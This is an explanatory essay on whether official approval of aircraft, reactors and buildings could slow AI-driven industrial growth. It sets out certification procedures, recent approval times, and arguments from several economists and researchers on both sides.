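# Hardware certification delay as a brake on AI-driven industrial growth

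## What has to be approved, and what an industrial explosion is

New aircraft, nuclear reactors and buildings need official approval before anyone may use them, and approval takes years for the most demanding designs. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says certifying a new aircraft type takes between five and nine years. Some researchers who study advanced AI think that robots and automated factories could eventually double the physical economy in about a year. At that pace, the stock of machines would double at least five times while a new aircraft type was being certified. These delays might hold growth back, or growth might continue through products that need no approval, through waivers and political pressure, or through countries that decide faster.

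Product certification is the official approval a design or product needs before anyone may sell or use it. Certification delay is the time from when a design is ready for review to when it is approved for ordinary use. Certification does not include a siting permit, which is permission to build or operate at a particular place and includes planning, environmental and grid-connection approval. A company can therefore have an approved reactor design but no site where it is allowed to build the reactor.

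### Explosive growth and the industrial explosion

Explosive growth means world output growing by roughly 30% a year, about ten times faster than in recent decades. At a continuous growth rate g, output doubles in 0.69/g years, so an economy growing at 3% a year doubles in 23 years and one growing at 30% doubles in 2.3. Doubling every year would require a continuous rate of 69%.

An industrial explosion might produce such numbers. It is self-reinforcing growth of physical production, in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. It need not coincide with explosive growth in world output. World output also includes things like haircuts and software, so a small stock of robots could double every year for quite a while without noticeably raising its growth rate.

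Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described the mechanism in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI. They divide the process into three stages, beginning with AI-directed human labour. In this stage, AI systems follow manual workers through cameras and microphones, advise each of them in real time and coordinate whole sites, which doesn't require better robots. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. Workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and the manual workforce might double as people left cognitive jobs that AI had taken over.

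Human bodies limit that gain, and the next stage, fully autonomous robot factories, removes the limit. Machines would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the whole array would reproduce even though no single robot copied itself. The last stage is nanotechnology, or production at a very small scale, on the reasoning that small things replicate faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and Davidson and Hadshar use such cases to put the limit on machине doubling time at days or weeks too.

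The one-year figure applies to the start of the robot-factory stage. Davidson and Hadshar derive it in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology run by cheap, abundant AI.

One way to estimate how fast industry could double is to calculate how long existing factories would take to produce output worth as much as their own capital. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note gives these figures in billions, evidently by mistake), which implies a doubling time of about two years. This is too optimistic in some respects, because complex factories often take more than a year to build and the calculation leaves out the cost of human labour. But automated plants could run day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar think that very capable AI management might cut the time by a factor of two to four. They estimate a doubling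 time of roughly a year or less.

The other estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working around the clock at twice the average worker's pace would earn six times that, or $240,000. At a cost of about $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that cost assumes rented factory space, and a robot population that doubles quickly needs new factories. Manufacturers would have to recover the cost of those factories in a year or two, whereas they now spread it over perhaps ten. Building quickly also costs more. These corrections raise the payback time to between one and two years, and the saving on human cognitive labour then brings it back to about one. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this estimate than on the factory one.

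They call the piece a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but the appendix that supports it ends with "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

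For certification, the assumption of today's technology matters more than the exact number. Factories that make more of their existing products need few new designs, and so few design approvals. New designs become important when growth accelerates. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before improvements in technology double the growth rate. Some of those improvements would be machines, power plants and buildings of kinds that no authority has reviewed before. They mention regulation only in passing, among the human factors that would affect the speed of the first stage. Their one-year figure is therefore an estimate of what the machinery could do without delays from regulation or other human factors.

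### How an aircraft gets a type certificate

A type certificate is an aviation authority's approval of an aircraft or engine design. After that approval, copies that match the design need no new design review. The strictest common version applies to transport aircraft. The FAA's *Transport Airplanes* counts every multi-engine aeroplane with more than 19 seats or a maximum take-off weight above 19,000 pounds as a transport aircraft.

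The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases. The manufacturer first briefs the agency on the aircraft and applies for a type certificate for the design and a production certificate for the factory. The FAA appoints a project manager and works out how many staff the review will need. It then fixes the certification basis, the exact set of rules the design must meet. For an ordinary airliner, most of these rules already exist. Where they do not fit a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions, grants an exemption, or accepts an alternative that the manufacturer can show to be equally safe. The manufacturer then drafts certification plans, which state whether it will show compliance with each regulation by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA must agree to these plans.

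While the manufacturer builds its prototypes, FAA staff audit the plant's quality system. The test phase is the most demanding. The manufacturer submits detailed engineering data and safety assessments, and FAA inspectors check that the prototypes match the drawings. The agency authorises and oversees the flight tests that count towards approval only after these steps. Boeing (2026) reported nearly 1,000 test flights for the 737-10, the largest version of its 737 MAX. Once the manufacturer has corrected the problems found in testing, a final board meets and the FAA issues the type certificate. The production certificate follows once the manufacturer has shown that it can build the same aircraft repeatedly.

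The applicant has to prove compliance and, according to a 2017 guide by the FAA and industry, bears full legal and regulatory responsibility for it. Applicants also bear most of the cost, since they pay for the engineering, prototypes and test flights. The FAA generally does not bill domestic manufacturers for its staff time, whereas the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) charges fees. According to EASA's *Aircraft certification*, an applicant has five years to complete a large-aircraft project under the agreed rules, with extensions if necessary. A certificate from one authority is not automatically valid elsewhere, so the FAA, EASA and their Canadian counterpart validate one another's approvals, often in parallel.

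A manufacturer can shorten certification by submitting a derivative design, which is a modified version of an aircraft that already has a certificate. The authority then reviews mainly the changes and amends the existing certificate. The FAA says this typically takes three to five years.

### How a reactor gets its licences

US power reactors need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) through one of two routes. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes both as of July 2020, and its outline is still accurate.

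On the older route, a company first applies for a construction permit. It submits an assessment of the plant's environmental effects and a safety analysis report, which covers the reactor's design, comprehensive data on the site, hypothetical accidents, and the features that would prevent them or limit the damage. NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to accept, then review the site's geology, hydrology and population, the design, the company's technical qualifications, radioactive discharges and emergency plans. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent body of experts, also reviews the application. The staff write a safety evaluation and an environmental impact statement, and the law requires a public hearing before the NRC issues the permit.

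The permit allows only construction. Before loading fuel, the company needs an operating licence. To get one, it files a final safety analysis report covering the finished design and the plant's operating and emergency procedures. The staff and the advisory committee review this report too. At this stage, a hearing takes place only if someone whose interests the licence might affect asks for one.

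The combined licence, which the NRC introduced in 1989, merges the two decisions. Before construction, the applicant submits roughly the information an operating licence would require, along with a list of inspections, tests and analyses and the results needed to pass them. After construction, the NRC checks the results against the list and, if they pass, lets the plant start. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, this removes the risk that a company spends heavily on a plant and then fails to get permission to run it. The NEI adds that the company must build exactly what it described, which is awkward for a first-of-a-kind reactor whose engineers are still learning as they build.

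Two further approvals let applicants settle questions early. An early site permit approves a location without specifying a reactor, while a design certification approves a standard reactor design independently of a site. A later combined-licence application can cite either or both, and the NRC does not reopen the issues it has already resolved. In May 2025 the NRC issued a related approval, called a standard design approval, for NuScale's US460 reactor, which later applicants for permits and licences can rely on.

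Reactor developers pay for the regulator's time. Under the fee rule the NRC (2026) issued in June, an hour of professional review costs $337, or $154 for developers of advanced reactors. The rule also sets fixed caps on many of the fees.

### How a building product and a building get accepted

Building approval in the United States is local. States and cities adopt model codes, chiefly the International Building Code, which the International Code Council revises every three years. A product that meets a standard named in the code needs little further justification. The maker of a new product, such as a structural panel made of an unfamiliar material, can ask a local building official to accept it for one project as equivalent to what the code requires in strength, fire resistance, durability and safety. The official may require test reports at the applicant's expense.

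Repeating that argument in every city would be impractical, so makers commonly buy an evaluation report. A specialist body, such as the council's own Evaluation Service, sets acceptance criteria, checks laboratory tests and the factory's quality control against them, and publishes its findings. Local officials usually rely on the report, though they can still refuse approval. The slowest route is to change the code itself, as happened with tall buildings of engineered timber. The council set up a committee on them around the start of 2016, the council's members had approved the changes by January 2019, and the new rules entered the 2021 edition. States and cities then had to adopt that edition, each on its own schedule.

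Every building also needs its own permit. The owner submits drawings and calculations, reviewers compare them with the code, and inspectors visit at set points, such as before concrete or plasterboard hides the work. The building official then issues a certificate of occupancy. The owner pays fees that usually rise with the value of the job. A building needs far less evidence than an aircraft, because the owner can mostly cite materials and methods that somebody has already tested.

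### How long recent approvals took

| Case | Approval | Start | End | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787-8 | Type certificate, new design | Application, March 2003 | August 2011 | 8 years 5 months |
| Boeing 737-8 (MAX) | Amended type certificate | Application, January 2012 | March 2017 | 5 years 2 months |
| Boeing 737-7 (MAX) | Amended type certificate | First flight, March 2018 | August 2026 | More than 8 years |
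| Boeing 737-10 (MAX) | Amended type certificate | First flight, June 2021 | October 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| Turkey Point 6 and 7, Florida | Combined licence | Application, June 2009 | April 2018 | Almost 9 years |
| Kemmerer 1, Wyoming | Construction permit | Application, March 2024 | March 2026 | 2 years |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | Construction permit | Application, May 2025 | September 2026 | 16 months |
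| Long Mott, Texas | Construction permit | Application, March 2025 | November 2026 | About 19 months |
| Tall timber buildings | Change to the model building code | Committee, about start of 2016 | January 2019 | About 3 years |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Manufacturers apply for a type certificate while much of the design is still on paper, so the years from application to approval include a lot of engineering they would have had to do anyway. The 787's eight years therefore overstate certification delay. For the two newest MAX versions, the count starts at first flight, when a complete aircraft already existed, yet it is no shorter. Gulf Times' *Boeing’s smallest 737 Max jet finally secures FAA approval* (2026) reported the 737-7's approval in August, and Haynes's *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification* (2026) reported the 737-10's in October. Two fatal crashes of the 737-8,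 in October 2018 and March 2019, came after the 737-7's first flight and changed the terms of its review, so its eight years are not typical either. Still, Boeing's larger 777X first flew in January 2020 and had no certificate by November 2026, when Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* expected another delay.

Reactor reviews have moved the other way. The NRC (2026) counted Long Mott's construction permit as its third for an advanced reactor that year. The first went to Kemmerer 1, TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor, which was also the first commercial reactor to win NRC approval in nearly a decade, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026). The NRC accepted the application on 14 May 2024 and planned on 27 months for the safety evaluation, but the staff finished about eight months early, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues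 Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor*. The commissioners voted on 4 March 2026, and the NRC issued the permit five days later.

Clinch River followed in September. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, plans a 300-megawatt boiling-water reactor there, and World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) puts the formal review at 14 months, four fewer than the NRC had scheduled. The site helped because it had held an early site permit since 2019 (Newsroom America, *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor*, 2026), so the NRC had settled many of the local questions years before the review began. Long Mott got its permit on 9 November for four gas-cooled reactors of 80 megawatts each, which would supply electricity and steam to a Dow chemical plant. The US Department of Energy's *Dow,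 X-energy Receive Construction Permit for Advanced Nuclear Project in Texas* (2026) describes it as the first advanced nuclear facility with permission to build at a US industrial site.

These review times are much shorter than the industry expected a few years ago. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), a group that favours advanced reactors, cited NRC estimates of three to four years for a combined licence and six to seven for a construction permit and operating licence together. If the construction permit accounts for about half of the longer figure, the 2026 reviews took roughly half the expected time or less. Rule changes, such as the one reported in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), may shorten the process further.

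The official review times understate how long approval takes, though, because they leave out the work before an application and end at the construction permit. TerraPower's chief executive, in a statement that Construction Owners published, cited more than four years of work with NRC staff, about twice the time from application to permit. All three plants still need an operating licence before they can load fuel, so these cases don't show how long full approval of an advanced commercial reactor will take.

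The regulator was sometimes ready before the developer. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reported that Dow had not decided whether to build Long Mott and expected to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027. The Tennessee Valley Authority had announced no construction date and was still negotiating over who would cover the costs. Only TerraPower planned to start within weeks, so a faster permit would have done little for the other two projects.

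A single row is weak evidence about buildings, because thousands of local offices issue permits, and their speeds vary so much that one project represents little beyond its own city.

### Design or site, before or after

An approval can cover a design once, or it can cover each place where someone wants to use the design, and the two would affect a fast-growing industry very differently. Aircraft certification is close to the first kind. Boeing waited years for the 737-8's certificate, but afterwards it could deliver thousands of copies without another design review. Even a long delay is small per aircraft when the manufacturer faces it only once for that many. Delay becomes a burden again if better designs keep arriving and each needs its own approval.

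Buildings are near the opposite end, because every project needs a new application and the number of approvals grows with the number of sites. American factory-built homes on a permanent chassis are an exception. Since 1976 they have followed a single federal construction code. An approved agency reviews the design, inspectors check the homes in the factory, and local building departments cannot impose their own construction standards. Local governments still decide, through zoning, where the homes may stand.

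Reactors need both kinds of approval. The Tennessee Valley Authority expects its permit to give later applicants for the same reactor a repeatable path, and the staff can presumably reuse some of their earlier work. But they will still have to review each new application. In September 2026, Blue Energy submitted the first part of its own construction permit application for the same design, at a site in Texas.

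The timing of control matters as much as its scope. Aircraft, reactors and buildings all need approval before use, so they sit idle while a slow authority decides. For many other goods, the law lets the maker sell first and holds it responsible afterwards through liability for injuries and recalls. The same technology can be regulated either way. In the European Union, a new car model needs type approval before sale. In the United States, the manufacturer itself certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and the regulator tests samples, investigates defects and can order a recall. Carmakers there face almost no certification delay, but they still have to meet the standards, and fixing a mistake in a million cars costs far more than fixing one in a prototype. Regulators can also intervene after approving a product, as the FAA did when it grounded the 737-8 two years after certifying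 it in March 2017.

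## The case that certification would slow growth

People who argue that regulation would hold back an AI-driven boom mostly write about regulation in general, or about how fast AI spreads through an economy. They treat hardware approval as one obstacle among many and seldom mention type certificates or reactor licences. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond reviews the theory behind forecasts of explosive growth. He expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine growth of 30% a year lasting, even with cheap fusion power.

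In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated the same question, assuming that AI can do most or all human work. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, put the chance of growth running at ten times its past rate for a decade at 10 to 20%. Besiroglu, of the research group Epoch, put it at 65%. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if its capabilities improve very quickly.

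### The argument in five premises

None of these authors makes a complete case about hardware certification, so this section combines what they say and fills in the gaps.

1. New hardware adds to output only once people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor say this of AI, whose benefits and risks they think come from deployment and not from development. The extension to hardware is an addition, though a small one, since an unlicensed reactor generates no electricity.
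2. Evidence of safety takes calendar time. Clancy says so of research in general and Narayanan and Kapoor of self-driving cars.
3. The public accepts little risk from novel machines. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this when they predict that societies won't let developers scale up risky experiments quickly. None of the authors shows that people would stay as cautious if the machines promised enormous wealth, and the argument needs that too.
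4. Incumbents, legislatures and courts defend the procedures. Clancy writes of entrenched interest groups and slow democratic lawmaking, and Hammond of property rights. The courts are an addition.
5. Slow sectors hold back the total, because fast sectors need what they produce. Clancy and Hammond both say this and take it from economists' models of growth.

If all five are true, new hardware comes into use slowly, which slows growth across the whole economy. Clancy comes closest to saying this about product certification. His list of regulatory obstacles includes FAA clearance for autonomous aircraft, alongside drug trials, planning permission, environmental assessments, professional licences and the rules that make Americans buy cars through dealers.

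### Why evidence takes time

Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In both cases, better technology produced better experience, which developers used to improve the technology. This process took a few hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for cars, because a car that makes mistakes can kill someone, so developers could expand each round of driving only a little beyond the last.

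This is good evidence that safety takes time to establish, but weaker evidence about certification. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so for most of those two decades no federal regulator had an application to review. Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulation played a small but helpful part, mostly through oversight and the threat of losing a licence. They think caution also helped commercially, because Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. A careful manufacturer might therefore test a new kind of machine for years even if nobody required it, in which case abolishing the approval would save less time than the approval takes.

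Narayanan and Kapoor give a medical example that casts doubt on whether AI could replace slow tests with simulation. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One input in its training data was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing were partly based on diagnoses doctors had already made. A simulated crash or reactor fault can contain the same sort of mistake, because engineers who overlooked something in the design may also overlook it in the simulation.

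Clancy adds that tests often involve waiting for a natural process, such as a disease progressing or a crop growing. Besiroglu replies that researchers could run many tests at once. This works for only some hardware tests. Ten prototypes can collect flight hours ten times as fast as one, but engineers can't learn what 20 years of radiation does to reactor steel any sooner by testing ten samples instead of one. They can speed up the damage with a stronger radiation source, but then they have to show that fast damage resembles slow damage.

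### Why the procedures might survive

People also have to tolerate the tests. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the researcher Ajeya Cotra said that developers have to wait for real-world data and that the public may not want to be guinea pigs while a system's faults come to light. Narayanan and Kapoor write that aviation regulators have held AI to existing safety standards instead of lowering them to encourage its use. The regulators could insist on those standards because they can punish companies that fall short.

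Clancy expects governments to update their rules for a world with advanced AI, but slowly, because much of the work has to pass through democratic politics. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious to everyone. They also find that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the slow parts slow. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a Knight First Amendment Institute piece mainly about the misuse of AI, they blame the weakness of the American state on decades of accumulating veto points and "creeping proceduralism". Such a state would struggle to rewrite its certification rules quickly even if most voters wanted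 it to.

Hammond argues that forecasters who say growth would break through regulation are "implicitly forecasting massive property rights violations" and a change of institutional regime. China's growth of 10% a year doesn't reassure him, because China started from a much lower base. He compares the difference to that of a passenger who can survive going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds but could be killed by going from 60 to 600 in the same time.

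Hammond's car comparison is vivid, but it is only a comparison. His point about regimes is more useful because it identifies what governments would have to accept to go around the rules, but he offers no evidence that they would refuse. He also treats all regulation alike, though some rules would be much easier to change than others. Shortening reactor reviews would be an administrative change, while seizing land for factories would come closer to the upheaval he describes.

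Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden takeoff in AI and decline to describe the world beyond the "advanced AI" they consider, so they never discuss robots whose numbers double every year. In a footnote to their 2025 guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds unless something like self-improvement breaks with past experience. An industrial explosion would probably follow such a break, so their evidence is weakest in the scenario where certification delay would matter most.

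Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) don't think approval procedures should stay as they are. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they announced a research group to study such bottlenecks. They agree that clinical trials, rather than drug discovery, would limit what AI can do for medicine, but they call this only the "starting point" and ask whether regulators could accept more testing by computer. On this view, people can change approval times, and a forecast that treats them as fixed will be too pessimistic.

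### How one slow input holds back the rest

Even a fixed delay in approving one kind of machine would matter little to total output if the rest of the economy could grow without that machine. The case therefore depends on complements, which are inputs that producers have to use together.

Clancy explains the idea with a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose invention requires many tasks, none of which can be skipped, and machines take over half of them and do them instantly. People still have to do the other half, so progress isn't instant. If the displaced workers retrain, each remaining task gets twice as many people and takes half the time. Automating half the tasks therefore doubles the pace of progress, and adding machines doesn't raise it further until they can do more of the tasks.

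The three economists had human labour in mind as the slow input, but the same arithmetic applies to a slow approval. An economy might make goods with robots and electricity, starting with 100 units of each. Robots need no approval and double every year. Power plants need licences, and the supply of power grows by 10% a year. After three years there are 800 units of robots and 133 of power, and after ten years there are 102,400 and 259. The table gives total output, which depends on how easily producers can use robots in place of electricity. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is below one for complements and above one for substitutes.

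| Can robots replace electricity? | Output after 3 years | Output after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (fixed proportions) | 133 | 259 |
| With difficulty (elasticity 0.5) | 228 | 517 |
| Easily (elasticity 2) | 396 | about 28,200 |

In the top row, output equals the scarcer input, so the economy grows at 10% a year and most of the robots stand idle. In the middle row, output is the harmonic mean of the two inputs, which can never exceed twice the smaller one. Robots raise growth at first, but it then falls back towards 10%. In the bottom row, the slow input has little effect.

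The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what this side has to establish. The input that needs approval must be hard to replace, and its supply must still grow slowly after its price has risen sharply. Besiroglu accepts that this mechanism exists but disputes how strong it is. He estimates that with three-quarters of tasks automated, ten times as many digital workers would have the same effect as doubling all human inputs, and he expects far more than ten times as many.

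Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" rather than any single one, with regulation slowing some sectors, materials or missing data slowing others, and nothing much slowing a few. The unhindered sectors might grow explosively, but their products would then become so cheap that they made up little of GDP, unless people wanted vastly more of them. Hammond quotes Charles Jones making a similar point, that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". This part of the argument is less secure for an industrial explosion than for GDP, because the stock of robots can double even if its share of GDP shrinks, provided the production loop doesn't depend on a slow input.

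Most of Hammond's case does not depend on regulation. The forecasts he reviews start from the formula Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A the state of technology, and α measures how strongly output responds to capital. Once AI can do all the work, labour becomes something that money can buy, like capital. Growth then accelerates if the returns to everything that money can buy add up to more than one, and slows if they add up to less. Ege Erdil and Besiroglu, whose 2023 paper Hammond criticises, find accelerating growth with α as low as 0.68, because they add 0.32 for the new ideas that research produces. Hammond expects the 0.32 to fall towards zero as ideas get harder to find. If he is right, explosive growth won't happen with or without certification, so his scepticism about 30% growth is not evidence that certification would prevent it.

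### Civil nuclear power as a precedent

The best historical example for this side is American nuclear power, which worked and had strong government backing but stalled anyway. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors, projected that they would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, already less than earlier projections. The share reached about 20% in the late 1980s and has stayed near there. After work began on Shearon Harris in North Carolina in 1978, the next American power reactor to be started and later finished was Vogtle 3 in Georgia, which took from 2013 to 2023.

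Someone who extended the curve in 1973 would have been wrong by a factor of almost three, even though the physics worked as expected. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, draws a similar lesson in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He lists nuclear power and supersonic flight among the technologies that worked but lost much of their impact to regulation or misplaced fears. Kapoor and colleagues cite his forecast of a "compressed" century of progress as typical of people who ignore such bottlenecks. This is a little unfair, because the same essay names legal requirements on clinical trials as a limit.

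Slower growth in electricity demand, high interest rates and poor management also held back reactor construction, so it is hard to say how much of the stall was due to regulation. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year before the oil crisis of 1973, a rate that doubles demand in ten years. Afterwards it grew by 2 or 3% a year, and utilities found they had ordered far more plants than they needed. They later cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978, along with many coal plants. Orders had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The interest rate banks charged their best customers then rose above 20% in 1980, which was ruinous for plants that took ten years to build and earned nothing until they were finished. Many projects were also badly run. Utilities with no nuclear experience ordered one-off designs, and builders started work before the drawings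 were complete and then had to tear some of it out.

Studies attribute part of the rise in nuclear construction costs to safety rules but disagree about how much. Charles Komanoff (1981), in *Power Plant Cost Escalation*, found that the cost of building a nuclear plant rose by 142% after inflation between 1971 and 1978, against 68% for a coal plant, and attributed the increases largely to measures against each technology's hazards. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, found that more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising labour. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attributed only part of that to safety regulation. Some of the soft costs were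 also regulatory, because some supervisors were there to prove that the work met the rules. Regulation probably accounts for a substantial share of the higher costs, but these studies don't support blaming it for the whole stall.

The history of American reactor construction is stronger evidence for a regulatory ratchet, in which rules tighten and rarely loosen, than for certification delay. Reactor builders suffered mainly from rules that required more concrete, inspection and paperwork, and that sometimes changed when a plant was half built. Long waits for the regulator's decision were a smaller part of the problem.

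The stall in nuclear power also shows that the effect of such delays on growth depends on whether substitutes exist. A country can suppress a promising technology for 45 years, which supports the claim that procedures endure. But the stall did not cap the growth of the US economy, because utilities burned coal and gas instead.

### What regulation has cost the US economy

In *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations*, Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto (2016) estimated that the growth of federal regulation as a whole since 1980 had slowed the US economy by about 0.8% a year. By their estimate, if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level, output in 2012 would have been nearly 25% higher, a difference of about $4 trillion, or $13,000 per person. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, published the paper.

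Coffey and colleagues measured regulation with a program that counts the terms "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required" in the Code of Federal Regulations. They weighted the counts by a classifier's estimate of how relevant each part of the code is to each industry, then matched this measure to data on 22 industries from 1977 to 2012. In their model, firms grow by investing in knowledge, and rules can raise a firm's fixed costs, make its production less efficient or reduce what it learns from a given investment. They estimated how each industry's investment, output and employment changed with regulation in the current and previous year, then reran the fitted model with regulation held constant.

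With only about 34 usable years per industry and more than 1,600 parameters, they had to assume that the industries resemble one another to some degree. They also had no outside event that changed regulation without affecting growth in some other way, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Past regulation helped predict an industry's later investment, output or employment in 61 of 110 tests, but past investment, output or employment helped predict later regulation in 53. Either growth or trouble in an industry may attract rules. John Dawson and John Seater, who counted pages of federal rules instead of restrictive words, had earlier estimated the drag at 2% a year between 1949 and 2005.

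The figure doesn't isolate the cost of certification. The paper counts a "shall" in a banking rule the same as one in an aircraft rule, and its data don't record how long anyone waited for an approval. The 22 industries include machinery, electronics, primary metals and airlines, but not aircraft manufacturing, electric utilities or construction, where the approvals described earlier mostly apply. The data also omit state and local building codes. The paper doesn't try to count benefits that GDP leaves out, such as cleaner air or fewer deaths.

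It is also unclear how the estimate applies to a much faster-growing economy. US output grew by about 2.7% a year between 1980 and 2012, so on these figures it would otherwise have grown by about 3.5%. If regulation always subtracts 0.8 points, growth of 30% becomes 29.2%, a barely noticeable change. If it always removes the same fraction, a little under a quarter, 30% becomes 23% and output takes over a quarter longer to double. The data don't distinguish between these possibilities, because no industrial economy has grown that fast under rules like these.

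## The case that growth would go around certification

Researchers who expect growth to get around regulation mostly accept that rules are costly. They argue that a very costly rule is hard to keep, because someone could get rich if it were dropped, or a rival country could gain an advantage by dropping it first. Like researchers who expect regulation to slow growth, they seldom discuss type certificates or reactor licences. But their arguments suggest four ways certification might fail to hold growth back. Builders could rely on products that need no approval, governments could waive the rules, competition between states could force the rules to change, or production could move to countries that decide faster.

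### Nuclear weapons or nuclear power

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and judged AI regulation "unlikely" to block it.

Governments could still slow AI-driven growth by regulating AI itself. Training an advanced AI system takes enormous computing power, and a building full of chips is easy to find, so governments could restrict the largest training runs. They could also forbid AI to work unsupervised in hospitals or courtrooms, or interpret copyright law so strictly that developers run short of data. Public support for such rules would grow if AI systems failed in a large and visible way.

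Erdil and Besiroglu argue that governments would have strong reasons to allow AI that could replace most human labour, because it might raise output by several orders of magnitude and give its owners a decisive military advantage. Restrictions would also become harder to enforce as software improves. In computer vision, by estimates they cite, better software halves the computing power needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, the power needed would fall between 180-fold and 10,000-fold over ten years, so a rule that at first covered a few giant data centres would eventually require surveillance of far smaller ones. They therefore expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect and has not stopped proliferation, more than the regulation of nuclear energy.

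Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, drew the same contrast in more detail in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours. France gets much of its electricity from reactors at low cost, but it could not ship that electricity around the world, and it was never ten times cheaper than electricity from fossil fuels. Countries that rejected reactors gave up some cheap electricity and cleaner air, but they did not lose the Cold War as a result. Nuclear weapons had no close substitute, so the major powers either built them or relied on an ally that had them. Shulman thinks an automated economy would have some of the military appeal of nuclear weapons and a far greater economic effect than reactors.

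### From AI rules to hardware approval

Erdil and Besiroglu's argument is about the training and use of AI, and only part of it carries over to hardware certification. The part about enforcement mostly doesn't, because software can improve until a forbidden system runs on modest equipment, while a reactor stays large, hot and connected to the grid. Their reason for taking regulation seriously is that governments can easily find large installations, which applies even more to factories and power plants than to data centres.

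They also count regulation as blocking explosive growth only if it keeps growth near its historical rate for several decades, and they accept that it might cause a delay. Most people would consider a certification system that postponed an industrial explosion by ten years a powerful brake, but it would be consistent with their conclusion.

The strength of the argument from large gains depends on the product. Erdil and Besiroglu compare a world with AI workers to a world without them, whereas a certification rule usually withholds one product. A government that drops the rule gains only the difference between that product and the next best one. That difference is often small, as it was with American nuclear power. The gain is very large only if the product is essential to the growth of the production loop, the chain of mines, machines, factories and power plants that together make more of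 themselves.

But that is also the condition under which certification would seriously slow growth. If an approval held back the whole economy, governments would face far more pressure to change it than they ever faced over reactor licensing. They may therefore change the rules more readily than the history of nuclear power suggests. It is unclear whether that would take a year or two or more than a decade.

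### Building with products that need no approval

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He bases this on US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. He assumes that robots and AI replace human workers but that production methods stay as they were in 2017, so his result, like Davidson and Hadshar's, doesn't depend on new designs.

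The economy Binder describes would mostly produce machinery, materials, energy and more factories. He writes that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters is irrelevant to how fast that economy can grow. Approvals may be similarly irrelevant, although Binder doesn't say so. Regulators demand the most evidence for products that carry passengers or treat patients, and robot factories could expand for a long time without a new airliner or drug.

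Energy is the most likely exception. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time, even without regulatory delay, because it is already a large part of the economy and needs a lot of capital. Licensing would add to that time for new reactors. Solar panels and batteries wouldn't need a reactor licence, but they would still need land permits. Binder estimates that an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

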